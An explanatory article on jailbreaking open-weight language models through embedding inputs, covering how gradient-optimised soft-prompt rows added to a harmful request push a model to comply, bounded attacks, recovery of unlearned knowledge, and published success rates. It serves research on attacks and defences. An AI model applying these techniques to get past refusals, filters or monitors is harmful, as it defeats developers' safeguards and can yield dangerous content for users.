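# Jailbreaks through embedding inputs: defences, and whether open-weight releases expose models to them

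## How a language model reads text, and what open weights hand over

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Most jailbreaks are text, but a less familiar kind uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model turns text into before doing anything else with it. Anyone who can supply embeddings directly can send inputs that no text could produce, and some of these inputs get harmful answers from models that refuse the same request in words.

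People can do this if they run a model on their own computer, but not if they use a chatbot through a website, where the conversion happens on the company's servers. The subject is therefore tied to open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Researchers have tried several defences, with uneven results. It is debatable whether releasing weights makes this kind of attack a greater danger, since a person who has the weights can also simply retrain the model.

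### From text to embeddings

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which come from a fixed set of word pieces called the model's vocabulary. Each token has a number in that vocabulary. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a teaching tool that runs OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in a web browser, uses the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Vocabularies have grown. Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens in 2023 and gpt-oss had 201,088 in 2025, according to a list in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 262,000 for the current Gemma models.

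Next comes a look-up. Every model contains an embedding table with one row for each token, and the row is that token's embedding. If the table *W* has *V* rows of *d* numbers each, then the embedding of token *t* is just row *t*:

$$e_t = W_t \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

In gpt-oss, *d* is 2,880, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The table therefore holds about 579 million numbers (201,088 × 2,880), about half a per cent of the 117 billion in the larger gpt-oss model.

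Training tends to give similar rows to tokens with similar uses. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much meaning the table alone holds. For each of a range of emotions, the study averaged Gemma 2 27B's table entries for the words of many short stories. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The study read the table directly from the downloaded weights, without loading the rest of the model.

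From here on the model works only with numbers. GPT-2 adds to each embedding a second list of numbers that marks the token's place in the text. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (24 in the smaller gpt-oss model, 36 in the larger). In each layer, a step called attention brings information to each position from the positions before it, so the numbers for "powers" come to reflect the "em" in front of it and the subject of the sentence. A second step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, which are its estimates of what comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole procedure for each further token in the answer.

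### The layers take any numbers of the right length

A text of four tokens enters gpt-oss as a grid of four rows of 2,880 numbers. The layers multiply and add whatever grid they receive, without checking whether each row appears in the embedding table. vLLM is a program for running language models, and its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a model normally gets its embeddings by look-up but "is not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary". The term "embedding input" refers both to the point where embeddings enter the layers and to the ability to supply them there in place of text.

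Text can produce only a small fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, four tokens can form about 1.6 × 10²¹ different grids, which is a finite number, but each of the 11,520 values in a grid could in principle vary continuously. Between any two rows of the table there are infinitely many lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word piece. The layers will process those lists too, though the output may not be sensible.

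Developers rely on this property for ordinary purposes. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts pictures into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each patch into a vector in the same space as the word embeddings, using little more than one large matrix multiplication. It processes sound in a similar way, in 40-millisecond slices. These vectors don't need to match any row of the embedding table. The model can process them because Google DeepMind trained it on them.

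In most models, the layers receive only the input embeddings, but the two smallest Gemma 4 models also have extra tables that give each layer its own information about every token. In the smallest model, these tables are almost six times the size of the main embedding table. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that the model builds this extra information from two parts, one looked up by token number and one computed from the ordinary embedding. An invented embedding has no token number, so it can supply only the second part.

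### Safety training and gradients

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage in which the model learns to refuse certain requests. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4 cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist jailbreaks and to refuse certain requests, including those for illicit advice. It also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the text the model first learned from.

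Safety training changes the weights, and through them the probabilities of the next token. After a harmful request, the words that open a refusal become likely and the words that open a compliant answer become unlikely. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues showing that models are most reluctant to comply in the first few tokens. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency with no separate mechanism enforcing it, and a different input can shift the probabilities back. Training against malicious inputs improved during 2025, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

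To find an input that shifts the probabilities, a person with nothing but a text box has to try things and see what comes back. A person who can compute gradients has a much better guide. A gradient is a signal that shows how to change an input so as to make a chosen output likelier. Write *E* for the grid of embeddings and *p*(*y* | *E*) for the probability that the model gives to some output *y*, say the word "people" after "Data visualization empowers". The gradient *G* is a grid of the same shape as *E*, and for a small change Δ to the embeddings

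$$\log p(y \mid E+\Delta) \approx \log p(y \mid E) + \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Each entry of *G* thus shows whether to raise or lower one number in the input, and how much a small change to it will matter. For a four-token text in gpt-oss, one calculation gives all 11,520 entries. All modern language models learn by the same calculation, but training uses it to adjust the weights instead of the input.

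The formula describes small changes to continuous numbers, which is why gradients suit the embedding input. A text user cannot make such small changes, because replacing a token swaps one whole row of the embedding table for another.

### Who holds what

AI auditors describe levels of access with terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, which can include input embeddings or the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (change its weights by training it further).

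The boundaries between grey-box and white-box access are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and keeps the white-box label for people who can also set the training objective. It describes access to input embeddings as the ability to observe how the model encodes an input. Observing embeddings gives a user much less control than supplying them, so a term that covers both is too coarse here. It is more useful to look at what particular kinds of user can access.

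A text interface is a service that accepts only text. The provider's software turns the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings, so every embedding that reaches the layers is a row of the table. The user sees the answer and perhaps some probabilities, but no gradients. Even a user who learned the contents of the table couldn't submit their own embeddings, except to the few providers whose servers accept them. The provider can also run separate filters over requests and answers. A service that takes images as well as text is a partial exception, because it accepts vectors from outside the table, but only those its image software can produce from pixels.

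A customer of a fine-tuning service can also change the model's weights, but only indirectly. The customer uploads examples of the desired behaviour, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them for the customer to use. The provider computes the gradients on its own machines and keeps them, and the customer still sends requests to the finished model as text.

One large provider is also cutting back such services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example of a model shared through fine-tuning access. OpenAI has since closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before 7 May 2026, and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

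A person who has downloaded the weights holds all of it.

| | Text interface | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text and read answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the weights | No | Yes, by way of the provider | Yes |
| Read the embedding table | No | No | Yes |
| Supply embeddings directly | No | No | Yes |
| Compute gradients | No | No, the provider does | Yes |

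Any open-weight release provides the access in the last three rows, without the developer having to grant it separately. The embedding table is part of the weights, and a developer cannot leave it out because the model could not process text without it. The developer also cannot block embedding inputs, because the look-up happens on the user's own machine, where the user can skip it. Computing gradients requires only the weights, standard training software and more memory than running the model does. The hardware need not be unusual, since the smaller gpt-oss model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory.

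Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI acknowledges that after a release, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw access. It would be equally unable to intervene in anything a person does at the embedding input.

### Search embeddings are something else

The word "embedding" has a second common use, which causes confusion. OpenAI and other companies sell services that return "embeddings" of a text, which customers use to search documents by meaning, group similar texts or recommend related items. These services do not open the embedding input of the companies' models to the public.

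A customer of an embedding service sends text and receives numbers, and cannot use the service to send numbers to a chat model. The numbers also come from separate models built for the purpose. OpenAI's two current embedding models return a single list of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers for the whole text, however long it is, while a chat model takes in one list for every token.

The two kinds of embedding differ greatly even within a single model, such as Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, an open model for search. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model looks up an input embedding of 512 numbers for each token and passes these through 24 layers. The model then averages the outputs over all the tokens, converts the average into a list of 768 numbers and scales that list to a standard length. This final list is the search embedding, which summarises the whole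 text. It can't be fed back in as an input embedding, because the model's input embeddings have only 512 numbers.

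## What counts as an attack through the embedding input

An embedding attack jailbreaks a model by giving it embeddings that need not match any token, while leaving its weights as the developer released them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the attacker keeps a harmful request in ordinary words and adds a few embeddings after it. A program then uses gradients to adjust those embeddings until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help.

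Let *E* be the grid of embeddings for the request, as before, and let *A* be a grid of *k* added rows, each with *d* numbers. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} \; \log p(y \mid [E; A])$$

where [*E*; *A*] is the request followed by the added rows and *y* is the start of a compliant answer. Only *A* changes during the search. Its entries can take any value, and nothing ties them to the embedding table. The search can fit *A* to one request or to many at once. Schwinn and colleagues call the second kind a universal attack, because the same rows may then work on requests that played no part in the search.

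They left the request's own embeddings alone because changing them risked overfitting, in which the model produces the chosen opening but the text after it gets worse. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar did let their simulated attacker change the request's embeddings. That is still an embedding attack, since the weights stay fixed and the altered rows need not match tokens. It is a little harder to judge, though, because the model may no longer be answering quite the original question.

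### Neighbouring methods

Most jailbreaks are text that anyone could type, such as a request wrapped in a story or spelled oddly. An adversarial suffix is also text, though it often looks like gibberish. A program uses gradients to find a string of real tokens, then adds it to the end of a request. Because the tokens are real, an attacker can find a suffix using an open-weight model and paste it into somebody else's chatbot. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded against large closed models. An embedding that matches no token can't be entered through a text interface.

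A method called PEZ runs a gradient search on embeddings, but it repeatedly replaces each one with the nearest entry in the model's embedding table and ends with a string of tokens. The attacker needs the model's weights to run the search, but PEZ is still a text attack because the finished input is text.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from a compliant opening it did not generate. Those words are also ordinary tokens, but prefilling exploits the same weakness as embedding attacks, which is that refusals depend on the first few tokens of the answer. In an embedding attack, the attacker instead searches for an input that makes the model generate a compliant opening itself.

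A person with the weights can also change the numbers that pass between layers, after the embeddings have entered the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes this from changing the embeddings. The distinction is useful here because intervening between layers tampers with the model's workings, which goes beyond choosing its input. Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) uses "activations", the general word for a model's internal numbers, but nearly all of its experiments changed the embeddings before the first layer. Fort adds that attacks on later layers worked equally well.

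Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the altered model may answer harmful requests written in plain words, for anyone who has a copy. An embedding attack leaves the model unchanged, so a person who wants another harmful answer has to supply the embedding vectors again.

### Borderline cases

An input's form alone does not determine whether it is an attack. A soft prompt is a short series of trained embeddings that steers a model without changing its weights, and most soft prompts have nothing to do with jailbreaks. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to research on more efficient ways of adapting models. One method from 2021 trained a thousandth as many parameters as full fine-tuning and matched its results on text-generation tasks. A simpler version, which used trained embeddings only at the input, caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew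 larger.

A company could use a soft prompt to make a model sort customer complaints. The prompt would enter the model at the same point as an attack and be found by a similar kind of search. It counts as a jailbreak only if it gets the model to do something the model's developer trained it to refuse. By that test, the intentions of whoever trained the prompt don't matter. If this prompt happened to weaken refusals, someone could use it unchanged as an embedding attack.

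Images are different because the user of an ordinary image service chooses the pixels, not the vectors made from them. Fort notes that some retrieval systems similarly insert the documents they look up into the model's input as vectors instead of text. Someone who controls that pipeline can write the vectors directly and so has access to the embedding input, but being able to add a document to the collection is not enough.

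A person can also tamper with a model before sharing it, either by altering its embedding table or by hiding code that shifts the embeddings as the model runs. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method. But in both cases the victim is whoever downloads the model later, so this is a problem of trust in shared files.

### Why numbers are easier to search than words

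Suppose an attacker wants the best 20-token suffix for Gemma 2 9B. The model's vocabulary has 256,128 entries, according to Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024), so there are about 10¹⁰⁸ candidates. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes the search as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions, and as too computationally demanding to repeat throughout a model's training.

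Programs that search for token attacks have to take shortcuts. For comparison, Fort used a simple search that tried every token in the first position, kept the best, then did the same for each later position. Even this took about 50,000 trials per position, and it chose each token without regard to the ones that would follow. Gradients can narrow the list of candidates, but swapping one token for another is too large a change for them to predict its effect reliably, so the program still has to run the model to see whether the swap helped.

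With free embeddings, the program can follow the gradient by moving all the numbers slightly, recalculating the gradient and repeating. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) calls this significantly faster than searching for jailbreaks among tokens.

Free embeddings also give an attacker more possible solutions than tokens do. Any string of tokens is a list of embeddings, so for a given number of positions the best free embeddings must do at least as well as the best tokens. A gradient search may not find the best embeddings, but an attack only needs ones that work. Tarasov and colleagues trained embeddings to make models reproduce a given text, and found that equally good solutions could lie far apart and point in almost unrelated directions. With that many solutions, a search is less likely to fail because it started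 in the wrong place.

### How much one position can carry

A rough way to compare the two kinds of input is to count bits. Picking one item from a list of *V* takes log₂ *V* bits. An embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and models commonly store each number in 16 bits. For a single position, that gives

$$\log_2 256{,}128 \approx 18 \text{ bits for a token}, \qquad 3{,}584 \times 16 = 57{,}344 \text{ bits for a free embedding}$$

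A freely chosen embedding has about 3,200 times the capacity of a text token. Over 20 positions, an attacker has about 359 bits to work with in text and more than 1.1 million in embeddings.

These are upper limits, and the second is far too high, because a model can't respond differently to each of the 2⁵⁷³⁴⁴ possible settings. Changing one number by the smallest possible amount will rarely change the answer.

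Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of an embedding's capacity a model can use. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single embedding until the model could reproduce a particular passage from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. An embedding in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B has a raw capacity of 32,768 bits. Training one reduced the model's uncertainty about a passage by about 2,120 bits on average, which is 6.5 per cent of that capacity but around 125 times what one token can carry. Strings of random words gave a similar figure, so the limit doesn't seem to depend on how predictable the text is.

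Some of that success depended on the test conditions. Kuratov and colleagues accepted 99 per cent accuracy and tested each token with the correct preceding text in place. When Tarasov and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B continue from its own output, an early mistake often ruined the rest, and average accuracy on 1,568-token passages fell from 99.96 to 40 per cent. Requiring perfect reproduction reduced the average length to 1,438 tokens. The result also depends on the search. With Gemma 3 4B, a different search procedure raised the average from 214 tokens to 697, so a low measurement may reflect a poor search as much as a limit in the model.

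Fort compared tokens and embeddings directly. The task was to make a model produce an exact sequence of random tokens by changing the start of its input. The length of the longest sequence that worked about half the time grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under the attacker's control. If one embedding controls κ output tokens and each of its *d* numbers has *b* bits, then the number of input bits needed for each bit of output is

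$$\chi = \frac{d\,b}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. For Pythia-70M, a small research model with 512 numbers per embedding, the comparison came out as follows.

| Pythia-70M | One token | One free embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 15.6 bits | 8,192 bits |
| Output tokens controlled | 0.12 | 24 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8 | 22 |

The free embedding has about 520 times the raw capacity of a token but only about 200 times the control, so tokens were more effective per bit. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. A better token search than the position-by-position one might narrow the 200-fold gap. The gap is still large, and Fort concludes that cutting input into tokens is "a very powerful defense" because it leaves the attacker so little room to control the model.

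Resistance to embedding attacks ranged from 15 to 49 across the eight models in the study, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters. If Gemma 2 9B fell in that range, roughly 1,200 to 3,800 of its 57,344 bits would be usable. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but it is in line with the 6.5 per cent that Kuratov and colleagues found for Llama 3.2 1B, which would give about 3,700 usable bits for Gemma.

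Usable capacity is not a measure of danger. In these experiments the researchers already had the text and used the embedding's capacity to make the model reproduce it. An attacker wants the model to supply the content and needs the added rows only to turn a refusal into an answer, which may take far fewer bits. Forcing exact words can even hinder an attack. The embeddings that Tarasov and colleagues trained almost destroyed the models' performance on other tasks that required a written answer, which is why the paper uses the term "brittle steering". A model in that state would be of little use to someone who wanted instructions.

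### Attacks with and without a distance limit

The attacks defined so far are unbounded, since the added rows can take any value. Much of the research on defences uses a bounded attack instead, in which the program changes the embeddings of existing tokens but keeps each one within a set distance of where it started. *MixAT* (2025) gives the standard definition. With Δ for the changes and Δᵢ for the change to row *i*, the attacker looks for

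$$\max_{\Delta} \; \log p(y \mid E + \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

A bounded attack keeps each embedding within a small distance ε of its original value. Most points within that distance match no token, so the attack still uses inputs that text could not produce.

The limit comes from research on image classifiers, where it keeps changes too small to notice. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after such a change, so a classifier that switches to "dog" has made an error. People don't look at embeddings in this way, so for a language model the limit is mainly a convenience in training, giving the developer a well-defined set of attacks to generate and train against. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* analyses a simplified transformer and finds that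 the theoretical guarantee against token jailbreaks depends on the radius of the limit used in training.

Someone who runs a downloaded model has no reason to keep an attack within the limit ε, and no software enforces it. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they wanted to know the worst a model could be made to do, while Fort left size-limited attacks for later work. Evidence that a defence withstands every attack within some radius does not establish that it would hold against a person with the weights, who can exceed that radius.

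Distance may also be a poor measure of an embedding attack's strength. Easley and Farquhar found that successful attacks with no limit barely changed the embeddings' length or direction, so tightening a distance limit gave them little scope to weaken the attacks gradually. In an appendix to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, they instead restrict the attacker's "effective bits" in two ways.

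One way to restrict an attacker is to limit how many of an embedding's numbers they can change. The lowest setting for Gemma 2 9B allowed changes to 112 of the 3,584 numbers, which cuts the raw capacity to 1,792 bits per position, still about 100 times that of a token. Fort's results support using this limit to adjust the attack's strength, since the length of text an attacker could control shrank in proportion to the share of numbers they could change.

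The other restriction limits how finely the attacker can adjust each number, by making the search ignore any gradient entry below a small threshold. Easley and Farquhar don't convert this limit into a total number of bits, which would be hard because the threshold applies to steps in the search and not to the final values. They report that without the threshold, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own method. They kept it even in the tests where the attacker controlled all 3,584 numbers, so those tests still involve a weaker attacker than someone running the model at home.

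## What embedding access adds to text access

A free embedding carries far more information than a token, but the extra capacity only helps attackers who can't get what they want by typing. The evidence suggests that embedding access makes it easier to get harmful answers from models that resist text attacks well, but makes little difference for the many models that don't.

### The attack that later studies compare against

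Most later work uses Schwinn and colleagues' attack as its standard example of an embedding attack. The first version of their paper came out in February 2024 and the final version that December. The two versions differ in their models, requests and ways of counting, so their figures can't be combined.

The final version covers seven models. Four were ordinary chat models of the time: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Two more, based on Llama 3 and Mistral, were defended with circuit breaking, which retrains how a model represents harmful requests internally. The seventh was a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and a separate AI model judged the answers.

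Schwinn and colleagues checked 20 outputs for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. By that count, it succeeded on 100 per cent of requests, even against the two circuit-breaker models. It did the same in a further run on the much larger Llama 3 70B.

The comparison included four text attacks. The strongest, which needs a handwritten template for each model, also reached a 100 per cent success rate on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2. None of the other three exceeded 34.5 per cent on Llama 2. On the circuit-breaker models, the best result from those three was 23.3 per cent for Mistral and zero for Llama 3.

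Embedding access made attacks on the ordinary models faster but achieved nothing that the best text attack couldn't. The embedding attack took a little over a second on average, while the text attacks took between three and a half and 37 minutes. The circuit-breaker models are better evidence for a real gap. Testing the strongest text attack would have been most informative on them, but Schwinn and colleagues didn't try it because there was no template for those models.

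An attacker can reuse one set of embeddings across different requests. A set fitted to half of the HarmBench requests succeeded on the other half 91.6 per cent of the time for Llama 2, 97.5 per cent for Mistral with circuit breaking and 96.25 per cent for Llama 3 with circuit breaking. Briefly fine-tuning Llama 2 worked nearly as well, at 88.8 per cent, but needed more memory.

### One output or twenty

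The first version of the paper shows that a 100 per cent success rate can depend heavily on counting any of several outputs. Schwinn and colleagues tested 520 requests and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. On Llama 2, one configuration of the attack succeeded on every request when any output could count, but on 68.5 per cent when they counted only the first output that began with the opening the attack was meant to produce. Success rates on Vicuna and Mistral stayed above 93 per cent by the stricter count.

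The same thing happened with requests that were not used in the search. Llama 2 gave at least one answer without a refusal for about 99 per cent of them, but with the final embeddings alone it did so for between 67 and 91 per cent, depending on the configuration.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two counts can be. If each output has the same chance *p* of being harmful, and the outputs are independent, then

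$$P(\text{at least one harmful output in } n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If every attempt on every request has an independent 18 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts will produce at least one success on 98 per cent of requests, so an attack that fails about four times out of five can look almost perfect. If instead 18 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure is still 18 per cent after 20 attempts. Real requests fall somewhere between these two cases.

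The right way to measure attack success depends on the attacker. Someone running a downloaded model can generate as many outputs as they like and keep the best, so it makes sense to count an attack as successful if any of its outputs succeeds. A user of a text service pays for each attempt and may attract attention, so the success rate for a single output is more relevant. Comparing an any-output rate for embedding attacks with a single-output rate for text attacks exaggerates the difference between them.

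### Refusal phrases or judges

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran Schwinn's attack on four small models and scored each answer in two ways. The first was the search for refusal phrases. In the second, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the whole answer, which counted as harmful only if both judged it harmful. The table gives the percentages for 520 requests from the AdvBench collection, alongside those for a text attack that adds a suffix of real tokens.

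| Model | Embeddings, by phrases | Embeddings, by judges | Text suffix, by phrases | Text suffix, by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8 | 46.2 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7 | 18.1 | 48.5 | 23.5 |

On three of the four models, the choice of scoring method changes which attack scores higher. For Llama 3.2, the embedding attack leads by 34 points under phrase counting but trails by five under the judges' scoring. Phrase counting both overcounts and undercounts successful attacks. A model may agree to write a manual but produce only empty chapter headings, which contain no refusal but also no harm. It may also give real instructions and add a remark about the law that happens to match a phrase on the list.

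The judges' figures are more trustworthy, and in them embedding attacks do modestly better than text attacks on three of the four models. These figures are well below 100 per cent, partly because each request got only one scored answer. They also don't isolate the effect of embedding access, because the embedding and text attacks use different search programs. Easley and Farquhar avoid this problem on Gemma 2 by running the same search with and without the restriction to real tokens.

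Li and colleagues found a much wider gap with their own embedding attack, which alters the request's embeddings instead of adding rows after them. The judges rated 72 to 79 per cent of the answers it produced as harmful, compared with at most 38 per cent for either of the two text attacks in the study. On HarmBench, the embedding attack scored 38 to 50 per cent, while one text attack reached 44 per cent on Vicuna. The embedding attack benefited from being allowed up to four passes at a request that had not yet worked. The answers mostly stayed on topic, so altering a request's embeddings seems to damage the generated text less than Schwinn and colleagues had feared.

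None of these counts shows that an answer would be useful. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers were correct. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, and found that it fell under attack. That suggests the writing was still coherent, although repetitive text also has low perplexity.

### Facts a model was trained to forget

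Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse, which is called unlearning. If unlearning worked, a jailbreak would have nothing to uncover. Schwinn and colleagues tested one such model with 55 questions about the Harry Potter books. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 per cent correctly, and a version retrained to forget the books answered 3.6 per cent correctly. Under an embedding attack, the retrained version gave the right answer at least once for 30.9 per cent of the questions.

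The recovery is less complete than it looks, because the 34.5 per cent comes from one answer per question and the 30.9 per cent from many. The 30.9 per cent also includes answers that the researchers read from the model's intermediate layers, which requires more than access to the embedding input. Counting only the model's normal output, the best result in a table in the first version is 25.5 per cent. Asking the plain question 100 times, with no attack, produced the right answer for 27.8 per cent of questions.

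A patient user could therefore have got these facts through a text interface, provided the software let them make the model's word choices more random. But when the embedding attack produced its target opening, 9.7 per cent of outputs were correct, compared with 3.6 per cent for repeated asking. The difference matters to someone who doesn't know the answer, because they can't tell which of 100 conflicting replies to believe.

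A second test used TOFU, a set of invented facts that the researchers taught to Llama 2 and then trained it to forget. The attack raised the overlap between the model's replies and the reference answers from 0.28 or lower to at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller experiment, an embedding attack raised Llama 3 8B's overlap with unseen sentences from the first Harry Potter book from 0.11 to 0.22. Embeddings may help to draw out text that a model memorised in training, though an overlap of 0.22 is far from a copy.

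### Do text and embeddings exploit the same weaknesses?

If embedding attacks succeed more often than text attacks, they may be reaching weaknesses that no text can reach, or they may only be reaching the same weaknesses as text attacks more quickly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence, because it tests many kinds of attack on the same models.

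Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. They also used a separate group of nine of other developers' models, all derived from Llama 3 8B. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with anything. They tested both groups with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. They count embedding attacks as tampering, even though these don't change the weights. The other five kinds alter the numbers passing between layers, delete some of the weights or fine-tune the model.

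The unlearned models were tested on multiple-choice questions about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. The original model scored 70 per cent, and guessing would score about 25. The best model from each unlearning method scored 24–32 per cent. The most effective text attack on each model raised its score only to 27–39 per cent, while the most effective tampering raised seven of the eight to 57–71 per cent. The eighth reached only 36 per cent, but its training had badly damaged its ability to write.

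Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. This is evidence about people who change a model's weights, not about embedding inputs.

The main result for embedding attacks is that, across the 65 models, those more vulnerable to text attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to embedding attacks. Che and colleagues then looked for the three attacks that together best predict how poorly a model will resist text attacks. The combination with the smallest error was two text attacks and the embedding attack. When they analysed which attacks tend to succeed on the same models, the main division was between fine-tuning on relevant material and all other attacks, so embedding attacks fell in the same group as text attacks.

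These results fit the view that text and embedding attacks mostly exploit the same weaknesses. They don't show that the two are equally strong, since the correlation could be perfect even if embedding attacks beat text attacks by 20 points on every model. The 65 models are also far from independent, as most are successive versions from the same few training runs. When the UK AI Security Institute tried a text attack that most of the researchers had not seen, the correlations with tampering attacks were weaker, and only those for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning were still clear.

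On the nine other models, fine-tuning again tended to outperform text attacks. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five text attacks, though nine models are too few to establish one. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn text attack.

The study's embedding attack was also weaker than one that a person with the weights could run, because it had to keep its changes within a distance limit and use the same changes for every question. The study therefore probably understates what embedding attacks can do.

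### When typing is enough

The argument that embedding access adds little is simplest for models that text attacks already jailbreak. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly. Three text attacks, none of which required machine-learning expertise, then had success rates of 98 to 100 per cent in every domain, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

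One of the three was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes to reuse. The other two took 45 minutes and two and a half hours to develop. The one that took longest also depended on prefilling the model's answer, which not every text service allows.

Someone who wants harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would gain very little from the embedding input, even with the weights on their own machine. Text jailbreaks already succeed 98 per cent of the time, so embeddings can raise the success rate by at most two percentage points. They could also do little to improve the answers, because the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

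### What a closed service keeps back

Some closed models resist text much better. FAR.AI tested four leading ones in July 2026, running several hundred thousand prompts that a program had assembled from known jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. (This is a stricter use of "universal" than Schwinn and colleagues'.)

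xAI's Grok 4.5 gave way for $58 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

Such results apply to a whole service, not just a model. The safeguards FAR.AI lists include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it replies. Only refusal training is built into the weights. Anyone with a copy of Claude Fable 5's weights could supply embeddings directly and run the model without the filters and monitors. The Leaderboard therefore can't show how much of the protection comes from limiting users to text.

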